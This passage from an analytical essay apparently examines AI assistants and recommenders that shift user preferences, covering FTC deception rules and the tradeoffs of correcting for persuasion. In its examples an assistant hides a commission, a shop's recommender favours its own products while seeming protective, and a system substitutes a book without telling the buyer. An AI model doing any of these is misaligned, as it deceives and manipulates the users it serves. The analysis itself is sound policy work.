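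Under American federal law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to show significant harm. Its Endorsement Guides also tell advertisers to disclose payments that people would not expect. An assistant that recommends a flight and hides its commission is therefore at legal risk. One that discloses the commission and then persuades as hard as it can is much safer legally, although the labels made little difference in the eBook experiment. The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive, but it must then show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

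### The case against heavy correction

All methods that measure or penalise shifts in preferences share a weakness, because true information changes preferences too. Suppose an advertisement raises the value a system records for a product by *d*, and a share *s* of that rise reflects relevant facts. Keeping the whole rise overstates the product's value by (1 − *s*)*d*, while removing it understates the value by *sd*. Removing the rise is therefore more accurate only if less than half of it reflects relevant facts.

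For the coffee whose maker truthfully reported a low level of a contaminant, *s* was 1, so removing the $2 rise would make the system undervalue a safer product. A designer who has no idea what *s* is could remove half of the rise, which limits the error to half of *d*. It would be better to estimate *s*, for instance by testing whether advertisements that state the noise level help quiet machines more than loud ones.

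Correcting for persuasion can also favour established sellers, because a penalty on later shifts in preferences leaves the effects of their past advertising in place. A new firm has to change people's minds to sell anything, so the penalty falls on its advertising even if its product is better. Qiu and Mei make the related point that people with limited time and too much information may benefit from a system that brings relevant products to their attention.

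Discounting preferences can also be paternalistic. A reader who asks for a sponsored thriller would reasonably object if the system counted her request as only 37% of a preference. The objection is much weaker when the system is guessing what she wants. It can give her past clicks less weight when it decides what to show at the top of a page and still sell her any book she orders. Refusing the order, or substituting another book without telling her, would need a far stronger reason, such as an earlier request from her to be held to a budget.

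Whoever designs the correction also gains power, because they choose the baseline, the size of the penalty and which parts of a person count as delicate. A shop that sells its own brand of coffee machine could classify rivals' advertisements as distortion and its own suggestions as help. Its recommender would then favour the shop while appearing to protect customers. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to avoid ranking people's preferences because it might be unethical for a designer to do that, but the designer still has to judge how those preferences would have developed by default.

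Outsiders can check some of this. Salvi and colleagues call for independent audits of the instructions that companies give their chatbots, and auditors could also run the holdout comparison and publish the baseline. Users could also help decide which of their recorded preferences the system uses. Maya could see that the system holds both a 3 and an 8 for milk frothers, along with the conversation that came between them, and tell it which to use. She might pick the 8 because the assistant's persuasion still influences her, and a designer who lets her decide has to accept that risk.
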